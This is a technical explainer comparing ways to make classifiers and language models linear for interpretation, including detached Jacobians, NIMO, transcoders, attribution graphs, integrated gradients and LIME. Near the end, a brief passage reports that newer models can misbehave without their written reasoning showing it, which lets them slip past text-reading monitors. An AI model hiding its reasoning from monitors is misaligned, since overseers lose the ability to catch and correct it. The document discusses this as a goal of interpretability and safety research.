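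Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning Approaches in Resting-State Functional Connectivity Analysis*, applied the same algebra to brain scans of 403 people with autism and 468 without. The features were 6,670 correlations, each between the activity of two brain regions. Their network also contained batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. After training, the rescaling is fixed, so they could merge it into the weights. The network's accuracy was about 69.8%.

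For each person, Hu and colleagues listed the 20 features with the largest exact weights. Fifteen features appeared in at least 95% of the lists, so the most heavily weighted features varied little between people. With LIME, the same procedure produced no feature that appeared in even 20% of the lists, although each list contained up to 300 features. However, only 2 of the 15 features differed significantly between people with and without autism. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network can find underlying features that a comparison of group averages misses. Their test shows only that a feature can have a large exact weight without differing visibly between the groups.

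### Freezing a language model

Language models use smooth functions that curve everywhere, so the model isn't exactly linear in any region. Freezing, the technique Golden used, still works because the main operations in many of these models amount to multiplying the input by a factor that depends on the input. Freezing treats that factor as a constant.

A simple case is the activation function Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the sigmoid is about 0.88, so Swish outputs about 1.76. Holding the sigmoid at this value gives the linear function 0.88·x, which matches Swish exactly at x = 2. At x = 1, the linear function gives 0.88, but Swish outputs about 0.73.

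A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. It can be seen as a classifier with one class for every possible next token. Golden freezes three quantities inside it:

- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of how much its entries vary. The divisor becomes a constant.
- The MLP layers multiply one signal by another, which acts as a gate. The gate becomes a constant. In Llama 3, the gate is the Swish of one weighted sum, and it multiplies a second weighted sum, which stays variable.
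- Attention lets a token take in information from other tokens, in proportions that the model calculates from the tokens themselves. The proportions, called attention weights, become constants.

What remains is linear in the token vectors. Differentiating it gives the *detached Jacobian*, which has one matrix for each token. ("Detach" is the software command that makes the differentiation treat a quantity as a constant. It doesn't change the model's output.) Multiplying each token's vector e by its matrix J and adding up the results gives the model's output vector y, from which a final layer calculates the scores of the possible next tokens:

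y = J1·e1 + J2·e2 + … + Jk·ek

This formula has no constant because the linear layers in many openly available models have no biases. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, doesn't reproduce the output. In the Swish example, the slope at x = 2 is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families, the largest being a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was around 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and around 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. In a revised version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), the error was below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Since the error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, it is almost certainly rounding error, and the linear system itself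 is exact.

The matrices are also close to *low rank*, meaning that a few directions account for most of their effect. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is 1 if a matrix turns every input vector into a multiple of the same output vector. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 for a Qwen 3 model and 1.06 for a Llama 3 model. The main directions often correspond to recognizable words. After "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to "most" and similar candidates, and the input directions included "bridge" and "Marin", along with words with no clear connection to the sentence. In the early layers, the directions were unintelligible.

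### Where the frozen system stops working

The title of the first paper calls language models "locally linear", but Golden uses the more accurate term "pointwise linear" in the revised version, because the matrices would be extremely different even a short distance from the original input. A ReLU network's linear form, by contrast, stays exact until the input crosses a boundary.

Golden argues that this matters less for language models, since their inputs are always sequences of tokens and never points slightly away from a token. That is a fair response to concerns about tiny changes, but people who want to understand a prediction often ask what would have happened with a different word, and the frozen system can't be used to find out. That requires computing new matrices for the changed sentence, which takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B.

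Freezing also hides part of each token's influence. If a word matters only because it directs the model's attention to a second word, the frozen system attributes the effect to the second word, because the attention weights that carried the first word's influence are now constants.

### Exact weights are not unique

Freezing either factor of the product in the two-feature classifier, f = x1 + 2·x1·x2, makes it linear. At (1,1), freezing x2 gives x1 + 2·x1 = 3·x1, with contributions of 3 and 0. Freezing x1 in the product gives x1 + 2·x2, with contributions of 1 and 2. Splitting the product into two halves and freezing a different factor in each gives 2·x1 + x2, with contributions equal to the Shapley values, 2 and 1. All three forms give the true score of 3 there.

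The forms differ in where else they are correct. The form 3·x1 gives the right score whenever x2 is 1, so it describes the effect of x1 when x2 is present. The form x1 + 2·x2 gives the right score whenever x1 is 1, so it describes the effect of x2 when x1 is present. The Shapley form is wrong at both (1,0) and (0,1). None of them is the uniquely correct linear version of the classifier at (1,1), and the choice of what to freeze determines which feature gets the credit for the interaction.

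The same choice arises in the MLP layers of the language model Llama 3. Golden freezes the Swish signal and lets the signal it multiplies vary with the input. Freezing that other signal and the sigmoid inside the Swish would also give a linear form with the correct output, but with different weights.

Reproducing the output is a weak test of the linear model's weights. For an eight-token input to Llama 3.2 3B, the eight matrices have about 75 million entries in total, while the output vector has only 3,072. A rank-1 matrix built only from an input vector and the output vector would also reproduce the output exactly. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it comes from the network's own weights, but neither its small error nor its low rank proves that it attributes the output to the right tokens.

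In a separate test, Golden used the matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate", taken from an intermediate layer, to steer Qwen 3 8B's response to an unrelated prompt. When their output was mixed into the model's processing of "Here is a painting of the", the model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden considers this evidence that the matrices capture real meaning, and it does suggest that their output directions represent the bridge. But a matrix with a rank close to 1 pushes almost any input in the same direction, so the three published examples are weak evidence that the weights on the input words are right.

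### Networks that produce their own weights

Researchers can design a network that calculates a new set of weights for each input and uses them in a weighted sum, instead of extracting weights from a finished network. The linear form is then part of the classifier rather than a surrogate that might not match it.

This design doesn't make the weights unique either. A network could represent the two-feature classifier by giving x1 a weight of 1 + 2·x2 and x2 a weight of 0, or by giving x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of 2·x1. Both versions produce the same score for every input, so we can't tell from the scores which is right. At (1,1), the first version's weights are 3 and 0 and the second's are 1 and 2, the same pairs that freezing produced.

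Shibahara, Wada and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning generates custom-made logistic regression models*, built a point-wise linear model that gives each patient a separate logistic regression. Their first version, in which a neural network output the weights directly, failed to learn the boundary between two concentric circles of points. They then made each weight the product of a number shared by all patients and a correction for the individual patient, and the model learned the boundary correctly.

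The model predicted five subtypes of breast cancer from 17,837 genes in 810 samples. With gene activity as the features, its average AUC was 0.975, compared with 0.985 for ordinary logistic regression. With the number of copies of each gene as the features, its average AUC was 0.862, compared with 0.853. Neither difference was statistically significant, so it isn't clear that these data required patient-specific weights.

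To check the weights, the researchers counted how many of the 50 genes that doctors use to define the subtypes were among each model's 500 most important genes. With gene activity as the input, the count was 41 for the point-wise model and 44 for logistic regression. The point-wise model therefore relied on relevant genes, but this check gives no reason to prefer it to logistic regression.

Shibahara and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot examine which genes influence the corrections. A gene might have a large weight in one patient only because a second gene is active, and the weights would not show the second gene's role. For example, when x1 has a weight of 1 + 2·x2, x2 affects the score, but its effect is attributed to x1. The researchers also compared the corrections with gene activity across patients and found links to genes that control cell division. These correlations are with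 the corrections as a whole, so they don't explain any one patient's weights.

### What NIMO's coefficients mean

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, placed more restrictions on the corrections so that at least some of the coefficients would have a fixed meaning. Their model is

f(x) = β0 + Σ xj·βj·(1 + gj(x without xj))

Each β is a coefficient that is the same for every input, and each g is a correction computed by a neural network. The correction for a feature cannot depend on that feature and must be zero when all the other features are at their averages. NIMO first rescales the features so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

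If every feature except xj is at its average, all the other terms are zero and the score is exactly β0 + βj·xj, so βj is the effect of feature j when everything else is average. Away from the average, the effect of feature j is βj multiplied by 1 plus feature j's correction, plus a second part that arises because feature j also changes the other features' corrections.

The two-feature classifier shows what this design settles and what it leaves open. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 equally often, rescaling turns 0 into −1 and 1 into +1. With z1 and z2 as the rescaled features, the score is

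f = 1 + z1 + 0.5·z2 + 0.5·z1·z2

NIMO's coefficients have to be 1 and 0.5. In the original units these are 2 and 1, matching the weights of the least-squares surrogate for the whole dataset. But the product can go into the correction for either feature. At (1,1), the contributions of z1 and z2 are 1.5 and 0.5 if it goes into the correction for z1, and 1 and 1 if it goes into the correction for z2. The explanation of an individual input is therefore still partly arbitrary, even though the average coefficients are fixed. Those coefficients also describe an input where both features are halfway between 0 and 1, which never occurs in this dataset.

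In tests on artificial data, NIMO predicted much more accurately than the other methods. With 50 features and 200 training examples, its mean squared error was 0.38, compared with 1.74 for the next best method and 13.1 for a lasso regression. It also recovered the true coefficients. However, Xu and colleagues generated these data by multiplying linear terms by nonlinear corrections, which is the structure NIMO assumes. On three real datasets, its accuracy was generally similar to that of the other methods, though it was the best on the superconductor dataset.

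The coefficients can also differ from other measures of importance for the same model. On the Boston housing data, access to highways was the most important feature by NIMO's coefficients but ranked fifth by SHAP for the same model. On a diabetes dataset, the two rankings were identical. A feature's effect when all other features are average can be stronger or weaker than its effect across the cases in the data.

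The restrictions limit what NIMO can learn. Because a feature's correction cannot depend on that feature, NIMO performed poorly when the correct output was x1² + x2² + x3². Adding the squares as features solved the problem, but someone has to know they are needed.

Pure interactions are also difficult for NIMO. In the checkerboard experiment by Rasmussen and colleagues, neither side of the visual field had any effect when the other was at its average. Both of NIMO's coefficients would therefore have to be zero, but the coefficients multiply the corrections, so those would vanish too. NIMO could only approximate such a classifier, by combining tiny coefficients with huge corrections. A reader who looked only at the coefficients would conclude that neither side matters, although together they determine the class.

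## How are language models made linear over learned features?

Golden's method puts its weights on token vectors, which are poor units for an explanation. Llama 3.2 3B represents each token as a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a single number usually has no meaning that a person could name. Adding up the numbers' contributions to a score gives one total per token, which is easier to read but doesn't show which property of the token mattered.

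Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". For this prompt, "Digital" matters only because it starts with a D. A single total for the word's contribution can't separate the effect of its first letter from the effect of its meaning, and it omits every step between the word and the answer.

The neurons in the model's MLP layers are another possible unit, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoder features, which far outnumber the neurons.

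### Transcoders

A transcoder receives the same input vector h as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, in two steps:

z = f(E·h + b)

output = D·z + c

The entries of z are the *activations* of the transcoder's features. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The output is therefore linear in the activations, and the only nonlinear step is f, which sets low values to zero. Training penalizes both output errors and active features, so only a small share of the features are active at any token.

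Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts where its activation is highest and the words its decoder vector makes more likely. This inference can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it was active only when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could check every two-digit addition, and such a complete check isn't possible for most subjects.

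They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads its input at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. With ordinary per-layer transcoders, an explanation often contains long chains of near-identical features that pass a concept on to the next layer. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%.

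### Building the local replacement model

If the transcoders simply take over from the MLP layers, their errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top choice for the next token was the same as the original's in only half the cases. To explain a particular output, they therefore build a *local replacement model*, which is specific to one prompt:

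1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalization divisors.
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder features.
3. At every layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the recorded MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, called the *error term*.
4. Freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their recorded values, as Golden does.

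The local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but the error terms guarantee this however bad the transcoders are. If a transcoder always output zero, its error term would equal the whole MLP output, and the two models' outputs would still match exactly.

### The effect of one feature on another

After these steps, the function f is the only nonlinearity left. The number that goes into f for a given feature is a sum of contributions from the tokens, the error terms and the features in earlier layers. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

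activation of s × weight from s to t

To calculate the weight, one passes the decoder vector of s through the frozen attention and normalization, then takes the dot product of the result with the encoder vector of t. The weight is therefore large if s adds something to the model's internal state that t responds to.

A path from the acronym prompt can serve as an example, with invented numbers and vectors of only two entries. Suppose that a "digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of (0.5, 0). An attention head copies this vector to the last token with a frozen attention weight of 0.6, and normalization divides it by 2. There, a "say D" feature has an encoder vector of (2, 1). The weight between the two features is

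0.6 × (0.5×2 + 0×1) / 2 = 0.3

and the contribution is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If other features contribute 0.5 and error terms contribute 0.3, the total is 2.0. Suppose f sets anything below 1.5 to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. "Say D" then has an activation of 2.0, and if its weight on the score for "DAG" is 1.5, it adds 3.0 to that score. The part of this that comes from "digital" is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8.

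If the activation of "digital" drops from 4 to 3, the total falls to 1.7 and the score falls by 0.45, the amount calculated from the weights. But if "digital" is switched off, the total falls to 0.8, below the threshold, so "Say D" also switches off and the score falls by 3.0 instead of the 1.8 calculated from the weights. As in a ReLU network, the linear form is valid only until some unit crosses its threshold.

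An *attribution graph* is a diagram of all these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, active features, error terms and likely outputs, and each arrow represents a contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and accounts for about 20% less of the model's behavior. It can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group similar features by hand, such as three features that respond to the word "digital".

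The grouped diagram for the acronym is easy to follow. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for the word's first letter, and those activate features for "DAG". However, the researchers did not measure how much of the output such simplified diagrams account for, and they deliberately leave out some parts they consider boring.

The weights change between prompts because they include the frozen attention weights. The part of a weight that bypasses attention is the same for every prompt, but many of the largest fixed weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable set of fixed weights for two-digit addition by keeping only the features active on these problems. For example, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both have positive weights on a feature for answers ending in 5.

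### What the error terms hide

An error term is a constant, so the graph has no arrows leading into it. A path traced backward ends when it reaches an error term, so the graph doesn't show which words in the prompt were responsible for that term.

The *replacement score* measures how serious this is by giving the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for nodes whose direct inputs are mostly features. It was 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones.

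Unusual prompts are harder to explain because transcoders learn from ordinary text. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where people often most want to understand unusual prompts.

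### What frozen attention leaves out

Given the test prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier word "Sally", which is correct but uninformative. Simpler models solve this kind of problem by finding what followed "Aunt" the last time, and that step happens in the attention weights, which the graph treats as given. Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

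In the numerical example, the 1.2 does not include any effect of the "digital" feature on the attention weight of 0.6. Such an effect is hard to include because the model calculates attention by multiplying information from two tokens, so the effect of a feature at one token depends on which features are active at the other. This is an interaction, like the product x1·x2. Ameisen and colleagues suggest assigning the effect to pairs of features, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

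The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity is what matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question may need to include that suppression.

### Testing a graph by changing features

Because an exact match of the outputs proves little, Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, one path works out the last digit and another estimates the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports the idea of separate paths.

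They also switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graph's estimates. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features influence which, though they are less accurate about effects many layers later. One layer after a change, the original model and the local replacement model responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

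Some of the successful tests were easier to pass than they look. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed, and they acknowledge that a direct link between two features is then almost certain to pass because it follows from arithmetic. It is more informative to test whether the effect continues along the rest of the path. The researchers also usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers where the effect on the output was largest. The tests are therefore good evidence for the broad outline of a path but weak evidence for the individual weights.

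### An application to planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used attribution graphs to study whether a language model prepares for a word before producing it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose between "a" and "an", and the correct article depends on the next word, "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models on 458 such descriptions. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

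In the graphs for the largest model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". They activated features for saying "a" or "an", which in turn raised the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen then ran several checks:

- They set the "accountant"-type features to zero in cases the model had got right. This made the correct article less likely when it was "an" but had almost no effect when it was "a".
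- They multiplied the same features by five in cases the model had got wrong. This greatly improved performance on "an", even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.
- They repeated both changes with randomly chosen features. Setting those to zero sometimes did harm, but multiplying them never helped.
- They changed the "accountant"-type features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker.

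The last check suggests that much of the "accountant" feature's effect on "an" goes through intermediate features, as in the graph. If the feature only raised the score of "an" directly, holding the other features fixed should have made little difference. Still, only a small share of the total influence in the graphs passed through the planning features. Hanna and Ameisen think most of the rest comes from features that indicate that an article comes next without determining which one.

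The evidence for planning further ahead was much weaker. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features during the second line of a rhyming couplet often changed the line's final word. But the words before it did not fit the new rhyme any better, so the models were probably not planning the line around its ending.

### Reconstructing activations and replacing the model

Two measures of a transcoder's quality are how well it reproduces an MLP layer's output (*reconstruction*) and how well the whole language model predicts text with transcoders replacing its MLP layers (*replacement*). A transcoder can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, suppose an MLP layer outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A reconstruction of (10, 0) has a relative squared error of about 1% but loses the number that later layers use. A reconstruction of (0, 1) has an error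 of about 99% but leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for always guessing the average. They measured replacement by the KL divergence, which is how far the replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and about 0.19 if the original gives two tokens 80% and 20% and the replacement gives them 50% each.

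They compared transcoders with a simpler alternative, a *sparsified MLP*, which keeps only the neurons with the strongest activations at each token (typically 32 to 128) and sets the others to zero. Without correction, the sparsified MLPs did badly on both reconstruction and KL divergence. They then trained one linear map per layer to adjust the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the sparsified MLPs had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders in every model tested, although their reconstruction was still substantially worse. Further corrections improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

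The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because part of the correction's training directly targeted KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct. One set of transcoders, Gemma Scope, still had higher replacement scores than the sparsified MLPs at the usual 10 to 100 active features per token. Despite its name, Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, since it depends on the size of the error terms. Transcoders were also much better at representing specific word pairs such as "social security". For 76% of 1,500 such pairs, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching Gemma Scope feature contained the pair, compared with 0% for neurons.

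Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons. Across 13 transcoders, these copies typically made up about half of all feature activations in the later layers, and up to 83% in the largest model. They also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's local linear behavior (its Jacobian) and that of the real MLP layer. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3 with either all the features or only the neuron copies, and about 0.05 with only the other features.

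The remaining features were also less reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. If a feature appears in just one training run, its weight may reflect that run more than the language model. These results mainly cover per-layer transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary.

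*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also favors neurons, reporting that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the model's internal state at once. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and example texts generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

### How complete can the account be?

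Attribution graphs were part of a larger plan to explain neural networks completely by splitting them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this plan as the Anthropic team's former main focus. Lindsey, who also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

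Anthropic made this change for practical reasons. Lindsey's team increasingly has to investigate why models misbehaved, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading their text may miss more. The team wants to catch such cases from the model's internal activations, which requires a reliable sign of misbehavior but not an explanation of every step.

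## Which properties of the classifier does each linear form keep?

At (1,1), KernelSHAP gave the two-feature classifier weights of 2 and 1, the exact form of a ReLU network gave 3 and 2, and freezing gave either 3 and 0 or 1 and 2. All of these weights are correctly calculated. They differ because each linear form keeps some property of the classifier, such as its score at the input or how fast the score changes there, and gives up others.

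### Gradients

The gradient lists the slope of the score with respect to each feature. If the formula f = x1 + 2·x1·x2 also applies to fractional values, the slopes are 1 + 2·x2 and 2·x1, so the gradient at (1,1) is (3, 2). It gives reliable estimates for small changes. For example, the estimated drop when x2 falls from 1 to 0.9 is 0.2, which matches the actual drop from 3 to 2.8.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which turns the weights into contributions. At (1,1) the contributions are 3 and 2, which sum to 5, although the score is 3. The sum is 2 too high because the method counts the interaction in full for both features.

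A gradient can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the feature's value is 2, the gradient is zero and assigns the feature no importance, even though the whole score depends on it. A classifier's probabilities flatten in a similar way near 0 and 1.

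Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients*, which uses the average slope along the straight line from a baseline to the input:

contribution of xi = (value of xi − baseline value of xi) × average slope in xi along the line

In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the line's length of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole score. For the two-feature classifier, the slope in x1 rises from 1 to 3 along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), and the slope in x2 rises from 0 to 2, so the contributions are 2 and 1.

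These contributions always sum to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, because adding up slope times distance over many tiny steps gives the total change. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. However, the contributions don't preserve the slope at the input, and they depend on the baseline. For example, with (1,0) as the baseline, the contributions at (1,1) are 0 and 2. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always gets a contribution of zero, even if the classifier relies on that pixel being black.

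Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in the two-feature example but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a score equal to the smaller of two features, with the input (1,3) and the baseline (0,0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller feature, so integrated gradients attributes the whole score of 1 to it. The Shapley values are one half each, because neither feature raises the score without the other. They acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

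### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the score and passes it backward through a neural network. Each neuron divides the share it has received among its inputs, in proportion to how much each one added to the neuron's sum. In formula form, input i of neuron j receives

Rij = Rj × (xi·wij) / (sum of all x·w entering neuron j)

where Rj is the neuron's share, and an input's total is what it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

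The first ReLU network from earlier computes f = ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At (1,1), neuron A accounts for 1 point of the score and neuron B for 2. A's point goes to x1, its only input. B's points are split equally between x1 and x2 because B receives equal amounts from them. The contributions are therefore 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, which sum to the score of 3.

The contributions can change if someone rewrites the network without changing its scores. Suppose an extra neuron computes x1 + 1 and passes the result to B instead of x1, and B subtracts 2 instead of 1. The network still gives the same scores for all feature values between 0 and 1. But at (1,1), B receives 2 from the extra neuron and 1 from x2, so its 2 points split into 1.33 for x1 and 0.67 for x2. The contributions become 2.33 and 0.67. The gradient and integrated gradients don't change, because they depend only on the scores.

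Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on the implementation a flaw. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists relevance propagation as independent of the implementation under its standard rules, but the example above shows the dependence under one of those rules. The claim holds for ReLU networks without biases, where the basic rule gives the same contributions as gradient times input. The dependence is clearly a problem for someone who wants to know how the score responds to the features, but less clearly a problem for someone who wants to know how the network computes the score.

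### Eight methods as local fits

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight methods each find the linear form with the smallest average error over some set of inputs, called the *neighborhood*. The methods use different neighborhoods and different measures of error, called *losses*. Some losses compare the linear form's scores with the classifier's, and others compare their slopes.

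| Method | Neighborhood | What the linear form should match | Result at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input with vanishingly small noise | Slopes | 3, 2 |
| SmoothGrad | The input with random noise | Slopes | 3, 2 |
| C-LIME (the continuous version of LIME) | The input with random noise | Scores | 3, 2 |
| Gradient times input | The end of the line from the baseline to the input | Slopes | 3, 2 |
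| Integrated gradients | The whole line from the baseline to the input | Slopes | 2, 1 |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature switched off | Drops in score | 3, 2 |
| LIME | Copies with features switched off, nearby ones counting more | Scores | From 2, 1 to 3, 2, depending on the bandwidth |
| KernelSHAP | All combinations of features, with Shapley weights | Scores | 2, 1 |

The proof for the slope-matching methods is that the list of weights with the smallest average squared distance from a collection of gradients is the average of those gradients. SmoothGrad is this average over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients instead uses copies of the input multiplied by numbers between 0 and 1. The score's slope with respect to that multiplier includes each feature's value, so the result is a list of contributions rather than weights.

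Many of the results in the table coincide only because the example is simple. Gradient and occlusion agree because the score is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. Multiplying by the input changes nothing because both features equal 1.

Methods designed differently can also give similar results on realistic classifiers. Garreau and Mardaoui found in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021) that for sufficiently smooth image classifiers, LIME's coefficient for a patch is similar to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

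### No method is best everywhere

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. A linear form's largest error is its error on the input it fits worst. Let d be the smallest largest error that any linear form can achieve. On the four inputs of the two-feature classifier, d is half a point. By the theorem, however accurate an explanation is in its own neighborhood, the same input has another neighborhood where the explanation's largest error is at least d.

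To prove this, take any explanation and the input where its error is largest. By the definition of d, that error is at least d. Let the new neighborhood be the line segment from the input being explained to this worst input. This segment contains the worst input, so the largest error in it is at least d.

For example, the gradient at (1,1) gives the linear form −2 + 3·x1 + 2·x2. This is correct at (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), but at (0,0) it gives −2 instead of 0.

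The theorem rules out a linear form that is accurate everywhere, unless the classifier is itself linear. However, the worst input could be very far away or impossible in practice, and the explanation could still be accurate on most of the line. Which explanation is best therefore depends on which inputs it should cover.

To choose between methods, Han and colleagues recommend a test called *model recovery*. A method passes if, when the classifier is linear, it returns that same linear model. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. For the score 10·x1 − 10·x2 at (3,1), they return the coefficients, 10 and −10. The other five methods return 30 and −10, which are contributions (each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value). For features that are either 0 or 1, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, because small changes to such features are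 meaningless. None of the eight methods passes for discrete features with more than two values.

This rule partly depends on what one wants to know. A contribution of 30 correctly measures how much the feature adds to the score, and dividing it by the feature's value of 3 gives back the weight of 10. A more serious problem is that switching features on and off ignores the values in between. If the score is sin(πx), it is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so occlusion at x = 1 would find no effect, even though the score rises to 1 at x = 0.5.

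The choice of neighborhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked as least important for a network predicting life expectancy. If a ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the prediction. When they set the features to zero, the five contribution methods did best, but when they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A researcher can therefore favor a method unintentionally by choosing a test that resembles it.

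### What each form preserves

The table below compares the main linear forms. For methods that measure contributions from a baseline, the entries apply when the reader adds the baseline's score.

| Linear form | Score at the input | Slope at the input | Average behavior nearby | Behavior on the whole dataset | Label at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gradient times input | Only in ReLU networks without biases | Yes, after dividing by the feature values | No | No | Only if the score is kept |
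| SmoothGrad | No | No | Yes, as an average slope | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Relevance propagation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| LIME | No | No | Yes | No | Often, but not always |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | No | Only as part of an average over all feature combinations | No | Yes |
| Exact form of a ReLU network | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its region | No | Yes |
| Detached Jacobian of a language model | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
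| Global surrogate | No | No | No | Approximately | Often, but not always |

Only the exact form of a ReLU network keeps the score, the slope and the nearby behavior together, because the network is linear around almost every input. For a classifier whose score function curves, a tangent plane can match the score and the slope at one point, but it becomes inaccurate as soon as the input moves.

### The score and the label

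A linear form that exactly matches the classifier's score at an input also matches its label there. But across several inputs, a form with inaccurate scores can predict the classifier's labels better than a form that matches the score exactly at one input.

Suppose the two-feature classifier has a threshold of 0.75. Its scores at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are 0, 1, 0 and 3, so the label is positive whenever x1 is 1, and x2 never affects the label. The least-squares surrogate, −0.5 + 2·x1 + x2, gives −0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Each score is off by 0.5, but all four labels are correct. KernelSHAP's linear form for (1,1) is 2·x1 + x2, which gives the correct scores at (0,0) and (1,1). But it gives 1 at (0,1), which is above the threshold, so that label is wrong.

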